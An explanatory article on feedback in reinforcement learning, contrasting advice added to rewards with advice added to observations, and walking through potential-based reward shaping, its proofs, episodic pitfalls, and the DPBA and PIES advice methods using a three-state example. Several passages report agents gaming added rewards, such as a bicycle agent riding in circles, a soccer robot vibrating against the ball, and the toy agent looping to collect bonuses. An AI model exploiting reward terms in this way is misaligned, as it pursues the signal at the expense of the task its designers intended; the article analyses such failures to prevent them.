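# Feedback in the Observation or in the Reward: When Outside Guidance Leaves an Agent's Optimal Policy Unchanged

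## The two ways to give an agent feedback, and what "unchanged" means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. When rewards are rare, this can take very long, so designers bring in outside help from a person who watches, a second program that criticises or, increasingly, a language model. Suppose the advice is "go forward". The designer can add a number, say 0.5, to the reward each time the agent goes forward, or leave the reward alone and put the words "go forward" into what the agent observes before it acts.

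Researchers have put feedback in both the reward and the observation. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) built an extra reward out of language, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) builds one from a language model's output, which it converts into a score on states. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) adds feedback to the observation. Its agents move around small simulated rooms. Every few steps, a language model receives a text map of the room, the agent's recent actions and the goal, and returns a suggested action. In one case, the goal is a purple key to the north, the agent faces north, and the suggested action is to move forward. The agent's observation then includes the code for that action and a flag that is 1 when a hint is present and 0 when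 it is not. The training algorithm is unchanged.

Feedback can reach an agent as a number added to the reward, which changes the quantity that training maximises, or as words added to the observation, which change only what the agent's choice can depend on. Some extra rewards are provably harmless and some additions to the observation are not, so the reward isn't always the riskier place to put advice. Still, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every extra shaping term is one more thing a policy can exploit. Telling the harmless additions from the others takes a few definitions.

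### States, observations and contexts

The usual formal description of a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It usually also specifies where the agent starts. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

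A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less: r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts there and follows that policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. There can be several optimal policies, since two actions may be equally good.

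All this assumes that the policy has access to the state, but often it doesn't. A robot's camera does not show what is behind a door, so two different situations can produce the same picture. The task is then a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which adds a set of observations and a rule for how states produce them. Because one observation may fit several states, a good policy may need to use earlier observations too. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore lets the agent's choice depend on the whole history of observations and actions so far.

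For language models, "state" has meant two things. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older training, where the state is a single prompt and the episode ends after one response, with the training of agents that call tools over many turns. In the older kind nothing is hidden from the model, whereas in the newer kind most of the world lies outside the text. *Agent Lightning* (2025) defines the state as the full snapshot of the running agent, the observation as the part of it that goes into the model as input, and an action as everything the model writes in a single call. When a model is fixing a bug, for example, the state includes every file in the project, even those it has not opened. The observation is the text in front of it, usually called the "context".

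*Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training language-model agents, uses an explicit rule to build each new context from the record of all earlier steps. The rule may append, summarise or drop material. Each step in the record has one field for the reward and another for feedback from the environment. A reviewer's remark can go into the reward field, where the optimiser uses it, or into the feedback field, in which case it reaches the model only if the rule keeps it in the context.

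### A task with three states

A task with three states, s0, s1 and s2, and two actions, "forward" and "stay", is enough to test most claims about feedback. The agent starts in s0. "Forward" moves it from s0 to s1 with a reward of 0, and from s1 to s2 with a reward of 1, where the task ends. "Stay" gives a reward of −0.1 and either keeps the agent in s0 or returns it there from s1. The discount factor is 0.9.

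Going forward from s1 gives 1, and going forward twice from s0 gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Staying once at s0 before going forward twice gives −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71, which is less than 0.9. Turning back once at s1 and then going forward twice also gives 0.71, which is less than the 1 from going forward immediately. So going forward in both states is the only optimal policy.

The other policies are worse. An agent that never leaves s0 receives a reward of −0.1 at every step, so its discounted total is −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. An agent that goes forward at s0 and turns back at s1 moves between the two states forever. Its value V satisfies V = 0.9 × (−0.1 + 0.9V), which gives −0.47.

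Now the advice. If "go forward" becomes a bonus of 0.5 for every forward move, the agent that finishes collects 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. The agent that circles collects the bonus on every lap, and V = 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.1 + 0.9V) gives 2.16. Circling now wins. The advice was correct in both states, and paying for it still produced a new best policy that never finishes the task. (A bonus of 0.4 would have been just small enough to avoid this.)

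If "go forward" appears in the observation instead, the rewards don't change, so finishing is still worth 0.9. The agent already knows which state it is in, so using the words can't improve on the best policy without them. In other tasks, this conclusion holds only under certain conditions.

The table gives the value of each policy from s0. The last column gives these values under a different critic, who gives no bonus but subtracts an extra 0.4 from the reward whenever the agent turns back at s1.

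| Policy | Task reward alone | With 0.5 for each forward move | With 0.4 off for turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward at s0, forward at s1 | 0.90 | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| Forward at s0, turn back at s1 | −0.47 | 2.16 | −2.37 |
| Stay at s0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

### Same ranking, same optimum, same learned policy

With the critic in the last column, finishing is still worth 0.9 and is still the best policy. But circling used to be better than standing still, and now it is worse. Whether the task is "unchanged" depends on which of three claims one means, and people often confuse them.

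The strongest claim about the task itself is that the ranking of all policies stays the same, and a weaker one is that the set of optimal policies does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the first claim implies the second, but that the optimal set can stay the same when the ranking changes, as it does in the table. The paper also gives the exact condition for each claim to hold when the transition probabilities and the discount factor are fixed.

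Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other: multiplying every reward by the same positive number, adding a potential-based term (a discounted difference of scores on states), and shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. The 0.4 penalty changes the ranking in the table, so no combination of these operations can produce it.

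The condition for preserving the optimal set is looser. There must be some function ψ on states such that, under the new reward, the expected value of an action's reward plus γ times ψ of the next state never exceeds ψ of the current state, and equals it for the actions that were optimal before. ψ then serves as the new value function. The penalty meets this condition with ψ(s0) = 0.9, ψ(s1) = 1 and ψ(s2) = 0. Going forward gives 0.9 at s0 and 1 at s1, which equal ψ at those states. Staying at s0 gives 0.71, which is below 0.9, and turning back at s1 gives −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31, which is below 1.

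The ranking of policies below the optimum doesn't matter for a learner that always finds the optimum. Real learners often miss it, so *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) suggests that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order. Suppose a learner has never taken the final step to the goal and is choosing between circling and standing still. Under the task reward it should circle, which repeatedly brings it to s1, one move from the goal. Adding the penalty makes standing still the better choice, and then the learner will never discover the goal.

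The difference between the two claims disappears when a designer wants a guarantee that holds for more than one task. The penalty leaves the optimal policies unchanged for this task reward but not for others. If turning back at s1 gave a reward of 0.5 instead of -0.1, circling would be the best policy, with a value of 2.37, and the same 0.4 penalty would cut that value to 0.47 and make finishing the best policy. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, ask which extra terms preserve the set of optimal policies for every task reward and every set of transition probabilities that the known structure of the task allows. If the agent's actions could determine which of the possible next states occurs, such a term must add the same total to every endless run from a given start, so it cannot change how policies rank.

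*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* proves a slightly weaker claim than "same optimal set", namely that an optimal policy of the original task remains optimal once the language reward is added. Its proof allows for further optimal policies, which may depend on how often the agent has taken each action, something the original state does not record. Feedback in the observation raises the same issue, because a policy that reads advice is not strictly a policy of the original task, which had no advice to read. We can still compare how well such a policy does on the task reward, and check whether the old optimal policies, which ignore the advice, are still among the best.

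The remaining claim is that the agent finishes training with the same policy it would have had without the feedback. Almost nobody should want this, since feedback that changes nothing about learning is a waste of effort. Jain and Grossmann's results show how much this claim can differ from the other two. On their easiest task, walking to an object in a single room, agents with and without hints both finished training with a success rate of 100%. The agents with hints reached 50% after 120,000 frames of experience, while those without needed 1.08 million. On the hardest task, picking up an object described by its location, the final rates were 29.5% with hints and 17.2% without. In the easiest task, the hints clearly changed the course of learning but not the final success rate. The result on the hardest task is more difficult to interpret, because a hint drawn from a map of the room could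 also give the agent information it lacked, and the best attainable policy might then be better.

Even if a learner reaches an optimal policy, feedback can change which one it reaches. When two actions are tied for best, the learner may settle on a different one with feedback than without it, even though the set of optimal policies is unchanged.

### Other places to put the advice

Feedback can also reach an agent by routes other than the reward and the observation. The most useful classification is in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, August 2026), a review that sorts methods into four classes, C1 to C4, by what they do to the task reward R. Bahrpeyma introduced these classes and states that they are not standard terms in the field. The review mostly covers guidance that changes during training, but the classification also works for fixed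 advice.

C1 adds a term to R. The bonus of 0.5 belongs here.

C2 replaces R with a learned or generated reward, as when developers train a language model on a reward model fitted to human judgements and refit that model as they go. If the critic's score for going forward were the agent's only reward, the agent would no longer receive 1 for finishing, and there would be no reason to expect the optimal policy to stay the same. Bahrpeyma counts invariance as undefined for C2 unless an explicit construction relates the new reward to R.

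C3 reassigns existing reward. One version spreads it over time. After a run that reached s2, the designer credits 0.5 to each of the last two forward moves instead of 1 to the last. The run's undiscounted total stays the same, and a run that never finishes has no reward to spread. Another version changes the goal after the run. It scores a run that got as far as s1 as if s1 had been the target, which can change the total.

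C4 leaves R unchanged and acts on another part of the learning system. The advice may act on the choice of action or on the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) treats advice in words as a probability distribution over actions and merges it with the agent's own policy. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) acts on the gradient by using critiques of single steps to change the advantage A, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average. The update replaces A with A + λu, where u is the direction of the critique and λ is its strength.

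Leaving the reward unchanged does not guarantee that training moves toward the optimal policy. In the three-state task, if the policy nearly always goes forward, turning back at s1 has an advantage of about 0.71 − 1 = −0.29, so ordinary training makes it rarer. If a mistaken critic approves of turning back, adding λu = 0.4 raises this to 0.11, and the next update makes turning back more likely. The task's optimal policy is unchanged by definition, but training now moves the agent away from it.

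Bahrpeyma lists action selection, the gradient, the division of value among several agents, and the choice of training tasks as places where C4 methods act, but does not mention the observation. Feedback in the observation still fits naturally in C4 because it leaves the reward unchanged, which is the condition that defines the class. The review applies the reward-shaping theorems directly only to C1, so any claim about what feedback in the observation preserves needs a separate argument.

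## Reward shaping that cannot change the optimal policy

The best-known failure of an added reward comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to the account quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). On each lap it collected reward while heading for the goal and lost none on the rest. Parr's lecture *Shaping* (2024) gives a soccer example, in which a robot rewarded for getting the ball vibrates against it, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

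The bonus for every forward move caused the same failure in the three-state task, but a bonus b for the step from s0 to s1 alone can be enough. An agent that finishes collects b once, so finishing is worth b + 0.9. An agent that turns back at s1 collects b on every lap. The value of looping satisfies V = b + 0.9 × (−0.1 + 0.9V), which gives V = (b − 0.09) / 0.19. Looping is worth more than finishing when b exceeds about 0.32. At b = 0.5, the loop is again worth 2.16, and finishing is worth 1.4.

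An obvious fix is to penalize the agent for going back. The penalty arrives one step after the bonus and is discounted by a factor of 0.9, so cancelling a bonus of 0.5 requires a penalty of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.556. The same penalty must also apply when the agent leaves s1 for the goal, to keep the value of finishing at its original 0.9.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this kind of bookkeeping into a general rule. Give every state s a score Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add to the task reward

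F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The shaped task and the original task then have the same optimal policies. This holds even if the scores are wrong, so they can come from a distance measure, a person's hunch or a language model.

The proof takes a few lines. Let x0, x1, x2 and so on be the states that the agent visits in one run. The discounted total of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(x1) − Φ(x0)] + γ[γΦ(x2) − Φ(x1)] + γ²[γΦ(x3) − Φ(x2)] + …

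The γΦ(x1) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(x1) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. After N moves, only γ^N Φ(xN) − Φ(x0) remains. In an endless run with γ below 1, γ^N shrinks to zero, so if the scores stay within fixed limits, the total is −Φ(x0). This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount.

So the whole ranking of policies stays the same, not just the optimal set. The differences in value between policies also stay the same, which is why, as Klassen points out, a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is nearly optimal for the original. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so a designer doesn't need to know them.

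In the three-state task, let Φ be 0.556 at s1 and 0 at s0 and s2. Moving from s0 to s1 now adds 0.5 to the reward, the same bonus that caused the trouble, but leaving s1 in either direction subtracts 0.556. The value of finishing is 0.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.556) = 0.9, the same as without shaping. The value of looping satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.1 − 0.556 + 0.9V), which gives V = −0.47, also unchanged. The agent still receives 0.5 for approaching the goal, but it gains nothing by repeating the loop.

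Bahrpeyma notes that it is too strong to put this as "a loop earns no shaping reward", as people sometimes do. An example in *Reward Machines* (2020) shows why. An agent fetches coffee, γ is 0.9, and the episode also ends if the agent breaks a decoration. Once the agent has the coffee, the potential of its state is −1, so doing nothing earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 at every step. Idling forever earns a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, and any move that ends the episode earns 0 + 1 = 1 immediately. The total shaping reward is 1 whatever the agent does, so the best choice depends only on the task reward.

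### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any change that lacks the potential form "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Every other bonus therefore does harm in at least one task, though not necessarily in all of them.

In outline, the reason is that an extra reward without the potential form must give different totals to two endless runs from the same state. Suppose run A collects 0.3 more extra reward than run B, in a task where the agent can choose either run and B earns 0.2 more task reward. B is optimal for the task, but adding the extra reward puts A ahead by 0.1.

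The small bonus in the three-state task illustrates this qualification. At b = 0.3, finishing is worth 1.2 and looping 1.11, so the optimal policy is unchanged. Suppose instead that going forward from s1 works only one time in five, and otherwise leaves the agent in s1 with no reward. Without the bonus, finishing is still the best policy, worth 0.64 from s0. With the bonus, finishing is worth 0.94 and looping is still worth 1.11, so looping is better. Whether the bonus is safe therefore depends on the transition law, and a designer who didn't know the odds at s1 couldn't tell. The potential-based version leaves the optimal policy unchanged in both cases.

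The original proof assumed that designers know nothing about the transitions, so any state might follow any other. Designers usually know something, such as that a robot on a grid can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues showed that this knowledge often doesn't make more kinds of bonus safe. If the designer knows which moves are impossible but is unsure about, say, where the walls are, potential-based terms can still be the only additive ones that are safe in every remaining case. As before, this requires that the agent's actions could determine the next state.

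### A starting guess that experience can correct

Potential-based shaping can't change which policy is best. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed precisely what it does change for a standard algorithm called Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table of Q-values, each of which estimates the return from taking a certain action in a certain state and acting as well as possible from then on. After each move, the algorithm shifts the Q-value for that state and action part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

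Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts with every Q-value at zero and receives the shaping reward as well as the task reward. The other starts with its Q-values for each state s at Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. Given the same experiences, the two learners make the same updates to their Q-values throughout training.

The first moves in the three-state task illustrate this, with Φ(s1) = 0.556 and a learning rate of 0.1. Both learners go forward from s0. The shaped learner receives an unexpected reward of 0.5. The unshaped learner receives no reward, but it already values s1 at 0.556, which is also worth 0.5 after discounting by 0.9. Both therefore raise their table entry for going forward at s0 from 0 to 0.05. If they now turn back, both have an error of −0.61 and lower the entry for turning back by 0.061.

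The two tables' entries for each state s always differ by Φ(s), so the learners behave identically only if their rule for choosing actions depends on the differences between Q-values within a state, not on how high the values are. Most common rules qualify, including always taking the action with the highest Q-value, usually taking it but occasionally moving at random, and softmax, which picks actions with higher Q-values more often. A rule such as "stop exploring once some Q-value exceeds 1" would make the two learners behave differently.

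For tasks with a small table of states, Wiewiora advised setting the starting values instead of using shaping. The equivalence between the two is a less useful guide for large neural networks, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it there. For example, adding the same constant to every potential should in theory make no difference, because it shifts all returns equally. But Bahrpeyma reports that it measurably improved shaping in the deep-network experiments in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

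Still, the result shows that safe shaping acts as a prior belief about which states are promising. Q-learning reaches the correct values from any starting table, provided it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, so experience corrects a mistaken potential. More experience will not correct the plain bonus of 0.5 for reaching s1, because looping is the best policy in a task with that bonus, and the agent learns this more accurately as it continues.

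Correcting a bad belief can take a very long time, though. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the starting Q-values are below the true ones, the time to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent tries something else whenever an action turns out worse than estimated. Parr also says, less formally, that a terrible potential can waste exploration and slow convergence, but that the damage is limited.

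The best potential is the optimal value of each state, which in the three-state task is 0.9 at s0, 1 at s1 and 0 at s2. Going forward from s0 or s1 then gives a shaped reward of 0, staying at s0 gives −0.1 + 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.19, and turning back at s1 gives −0.1 + 0.81 − 1 = −0.29. Each mistake immediately lowers the agent's reward by as much as it would eventually have lowered the agent's return, so a learner that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly.

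Designers approximate these values, since an agent would not need training if they were already known. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this on a grid where each step earns a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They assumed that each attempted move makes about 0.8 squares of progress and set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away has a potential of −10. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential combined the number of flags collected with an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly.

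### What happens when the run ends

The proof relied on γ^N Φ(xN) going to zero, but most training runs end before it does, because the agent reaches a goal or a time limit. The potential of the last state then stays in the total reward.

Suppose Φ is 0 at s0 and s1 and −2 at s2. The final move now gives a reward of 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so finishing is worth 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72. The loop never reaches s2, so it is still worth −0.47. Looping is now the best policy, even though the extra reward has exactly the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Any potential below about −1.7 at s2 has this effect.

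The theorem still holds here. If the run continued and the agent rested in s2, each further step would add 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. Discounted to the start of the run, these rewards would total 1.62, which is exactly the difference between −0.72 and 0.9. The agent doesn't receive them because the run ends.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) works out the remaining term and gives an example with two goals. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ, and prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested making the extra reward zero on the last move, but this shifts the problem back a step, to the potentials of the states just before the goals. The 2017 paper instead sets the potential to zero at whatever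 state ends the run. The agent's final move then takes away any potential it has gained, or restores any it has lost.

A time limit also ends a run. If training stops every run after 100 steps, the state at step 100 must be given zero potential in that run, even if it is an ordinary state in the middle of the task. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it earlier in another run. This is easy to miss, since the code that computes Φ from the state doesn't otherwise need the step count. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* gives the same condition and connects it to Wiewiora's result. The Q-values of a terminal state must be zero, so a potential that stands in for them must be zero too.

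The condition requires good and bad endings to have the same potential, so shaping can't steer an agent away from a bad one. In the coffee task from *Reward Machines*, the agent receives an extra 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, depending on whether it already has the coffee. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but it at first misleads an agent that has not yet delivered any coffee.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives up the guarantee for a related reason. If a task's only reward is at a distant goal, every failed run from the same start has the same shaped return, −Φ(x0), no matter how close it came. The paper's method keeps non-zero potentials at the end of a run, so runs that came close have higher returns and continue to guide exploration towards the goal. This is a reasonable trade if learning is otherwise hopeless, but the designer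 then has to check the resulting policy on the task reward.

### Potentials that change during training

A fixed potential can't make use of anything that the feedback source learns along the way. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the potential may change at every step if the designer keeps track of time correctly. The extra reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

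where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The score that the agent receives on arriving in a state is then the same score that it pays back on leaving, whatever the critic has decided in the meantime. The sum cancels as before and leaves only the potential of the first state at the first moment.

The bicycle problem returns if F uses the critic's scores from the wrong times. Suppose a critic rates s1 at 0.556 while the agent is in s0, and at 0 once the agent arrives. If the designer computes both parts of F from the critic's scores at the start of each move, the agent receives 0.5 for going to s1 and loses nothing for leaving. This is equivalent to the plain bonus, so the loop is worth 2.16 and finishing is worth 1.4. Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule, the score used when the agent arrives at s1 is also the score subtracted when it leaves,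 so the loop is again worth −0.47.

Devlin and Kudenko showed that an agent can settle on a policy even when the potential keeps changing at random, although some researchers had previously argued that the potential must settle first. They also proved that no choice of starting Q-values can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, because the starting values are set before the later changes occur. A changing potential can influence exploration throughout training without altering the goal. When several agents learn together, this shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent would gain by changing its own policy alone, but it can affect which equilibrium the group reaches.

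Many modern algorithms store old moves and train on them again later, which makes the timing harder. According to Bahrpeyma, updating the arrival score of a stored move while keeping its old departure score breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both scores from the current potential is valid shaping at that moment, but the learner then trains on a series of slightly different rewards, and the theorem does not cover how well it will learn from them.

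Bahrpeyma also says that when the potential depends on the learner's own parameters or stored data, the guarantee applies to a larger problem that includes those quantities, not to the original MDP. The scores within a single run still cancel, as long as the times match. But the original states no longer have a fixed reward, which the standard convergence results assume.

### Other changes that leave the optimum alone

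Once the task is fixed and known, many more changes leave the optimal policy unchanged, such as the 0.4 penalty for turning back at s1. Skalse and colleagues identified exactly which reward changes leave various things unaffected in a given MDP. Potential-based terms appear repeatedly in their results, as does redistribution, which shifts reward among an action's outcomes while keeping the expected reward the same. For example, in the version of the task where going forward from s1 works one time in five, giving a reward of 0.2 for every attempt instead of 1 for every success is a redistribution.

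| What must stay the same | Changes to the reward that keep it the same |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Every change that meets the condition on ψ, including positive scaling, potential-based terms and redistribution |
| The action probabilities of a softmax policy | Potential-based terms and redistribution |
| The optimal Q-values | Redistribution only |
| The return of every run from the start | Potential-based terms with Φ = 0 at the start, and any change to moves that no run can reach |

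The softmax row matters because many learners continue to take suboptimal actions some of the time. A softmax policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of a fixed constant times the action's advantage. If the constant is 1, the agent turns back at s1 about 43% of the time, since the advantage of turning back is −0.29. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy the same but changes this advantage to −0.58, and the figure falls to 36%. Adding a potential-based term instead leaves it at 43%.

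Researchers have also looked for safe ways to use bonuses that have no natural potential, such as a reward for visiting unfamiliar places. Some corrections subtract the full bonus by the end of the episode. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, instead adjust the bonus during training, using the learner's own estimates of how good each action is for the task. Their method lowers the bonus where it would make a worse action look as good as a better one, and raises it where it would discourage a good action.

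Bahrpeyma reports that on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, this kept the benefit of the exploration bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. The guarantee is more fragile than the potential-based one because it assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and in practice the correction can only be as good as the learner's estimates.

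### When the designer wants a different optimum

All of this assumes that the task reward already describes what the designer wants. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) starts from a task where it doesn't. A simulated robot arm must reach a target without hitting two pillars, whose size and exact position it cannot observe. The reward penalises collisions and every step taken, so the best path passes as close to the pillars as possible. An arm following that path would hit a pillar if it were replaced with a thicker one.

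Hao adds a penalty, called a potential field and written Φ, for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar. Despite its name and symbol, this is not potential-based shaping, because the agent receives the penalty Φ itself at every step it spends near a pillar. Under the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), a reward for leaving would offset the penalty for approaching, and skimming past the pillar would still be the best path. Hao states that the added term changes the optimal policy by construction.

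With the penalty, the arm kept at least 47.9 millimetres from the pillars, compared with 9.6 without it, and its path was about 19% longer. As the pillars' radius grew from 3 to 5.5 centimetres, the arm with the penalty still reached the target without a collision in more than 88% of runs. At the largest radius, the arm without it did so in less than 10%. Simply making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

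## Turning arbitrary advice into a training signal

Potential-based shaping needs a score for every state, but advice rarely comes in that form. A teacher who calls out "go forward" is judging an action. She hasn't said how much better it is to be in s1 than in s0, and may not have an opinion. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) proposed that a shaping method should accept any advice, leave the optimal policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. They then showed that an established method can change the optimal policy, and that once this is corrected, the method no longer speeds up learning when the advice is good.

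### Learning a potential from the advice

The method builds on an idea from Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, who let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The extra reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum over a run still cancels, and leaves −Φ(s, a) for the first state and action. But this remainder differs between actions, so the agent can't simply take the action with the highest shaped Q-value. It has to add Φ(s, a) back to each Q-value before comparing them.

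Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, used such potentials to express any advice. In their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), the adviser gives rewards, such as 0.5 for every forward move. The agent doesn't receive these directly but uses them to learn Φ, with the same kind of update as for its Q-values but with the sign of the advice reversed. Once Φ has converged, Φ(s, a) equals minus the advice plus γΦ(s′, a′) on average. The agent therefore receives the advice, on average, as the difference of potentials F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

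Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent should add Φ0, the potential at the start of training, back to its shaped Q-values. If Φ0 is zero, the agent can act on those Q-values directly.

This should look suspicious, because if F settles at the advice, the agent receives a plain bonus of 0.5 for every forward move, and in the three-state task that bonus makes circling the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof. The extra rewards from any step t onwards sum to −Φt(s, a), where Φt is the potential at that step, so Φ0 is the right correction only for the first action of training.

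Suppose the agent circles and both tables have settled. At s1, the shaped Q-values are 1.5 for going forward and 1.84 for turning back, so an agent that uses them alone keeps turning back. Φ is −0.5 for going forward and −2.37 for turning back, because turning back leads to endless further forward moves that the adviser rewards. An agent that adds Φ to the Q-values gets 1.00 for going forward and −0.53 for turning back, so it goes forward.

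Behboudian and colleagues first repeated the earlier tests, in which an agent crosses a 20 × 20 grid or balances a pole on a cart, and confirmed that DPBA learns faster with good advice. They then ran the first test with bad advice, using a grid of four squares and an adviser who gave +1 for each move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, DPBA did not settle on the optimal policy, even when they raised the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5. The agent did find the optimal policy when they added Φt back.

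They then gave the corrected agent good advice, and to their surprise it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. This happened because the correction uses the latest value of Φ, while the rewards the agent received earlier contain older values. With positive advice, Φ starts at zero and keeps falling, so the correction subtracts more than the shaping has so far added.

When the agent first goes forward from s1, with both learning rates at 0.1, Φ is zero. The shaping reward is therefore zero, and the Q-value rises to 0.1, as it would without advice. The adviser approves of the move, but the update lowers Φ to −0.05, so the agent values going forward at 0.05 instead of 0.1 when it next compares its actions. After a second approved move, it values going forward at 0.10, about half the 0.19 it would have reached without advice.

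### Biasing the choice instead of the reward

The alternative that Behboudian and colleagues proposed, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and learns Φ separately, as in DPBA. When it acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The minus sign cancels the sign reversal in the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the agent is an ordinary learner.

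While ξ is positive, the agent in effect prefers the policy that is best for the task reward plus ξ times the advice. With the adviser who gives 0.5 for each forward move, an agent whose tables have settled circles at first. It prefers finishing once ξ drops below about 0.82, which takes ten episodes if C is 50. Worse advice would mislead the agent for longer, but it always stops doing so by the time ξ reaches zero. The guarantee applies only to the end result of learning, so it doesn't help a designer who stops training while ξ is still high.

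PIES found the optimal policy on the four-square grid with the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned slightly faster than the plain learner on that grid and clearly faster on the large grid and the cart. But Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice, using 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one on the small grid. These results show PIES at its best, because a designer who knew in advance which adviser was bad would not use it.

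Bahrpeyma points out that fading a shaping reward in the same way, by multiplying a fixed potential-based term by a shrinking weight w, breaks the exact guarantee. Let Φ(s1) be 0.556 again, and suppose w falls from 1 to 0.5 while the agent is in s1. The agent receives 0.5 on arrival but loses only 0.278 on leaving. To preserve the guarantee, the weight has to go inside the potential, as γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w′ is the weight on arrival. The agent then receives 0.25 on arrival, which equals the 0.278 it loses on leaving, discounted by one step.

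In a different tradition, *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) argues that a person who says "right" or "wrong" is giving evidence about which action is correct, rather than a reward. Suppose each label is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and an action has received three "rights" and one "wrong". Each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is correct by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, this gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. The agent combines this probability with the one from its own experience of the task.

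A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting the labels essentially converts them to values. That is a fair description of the arithmetic, but the agent never adds these numbers to its return, so it can't accumulate them by going in circles, as the bicycle rider did.

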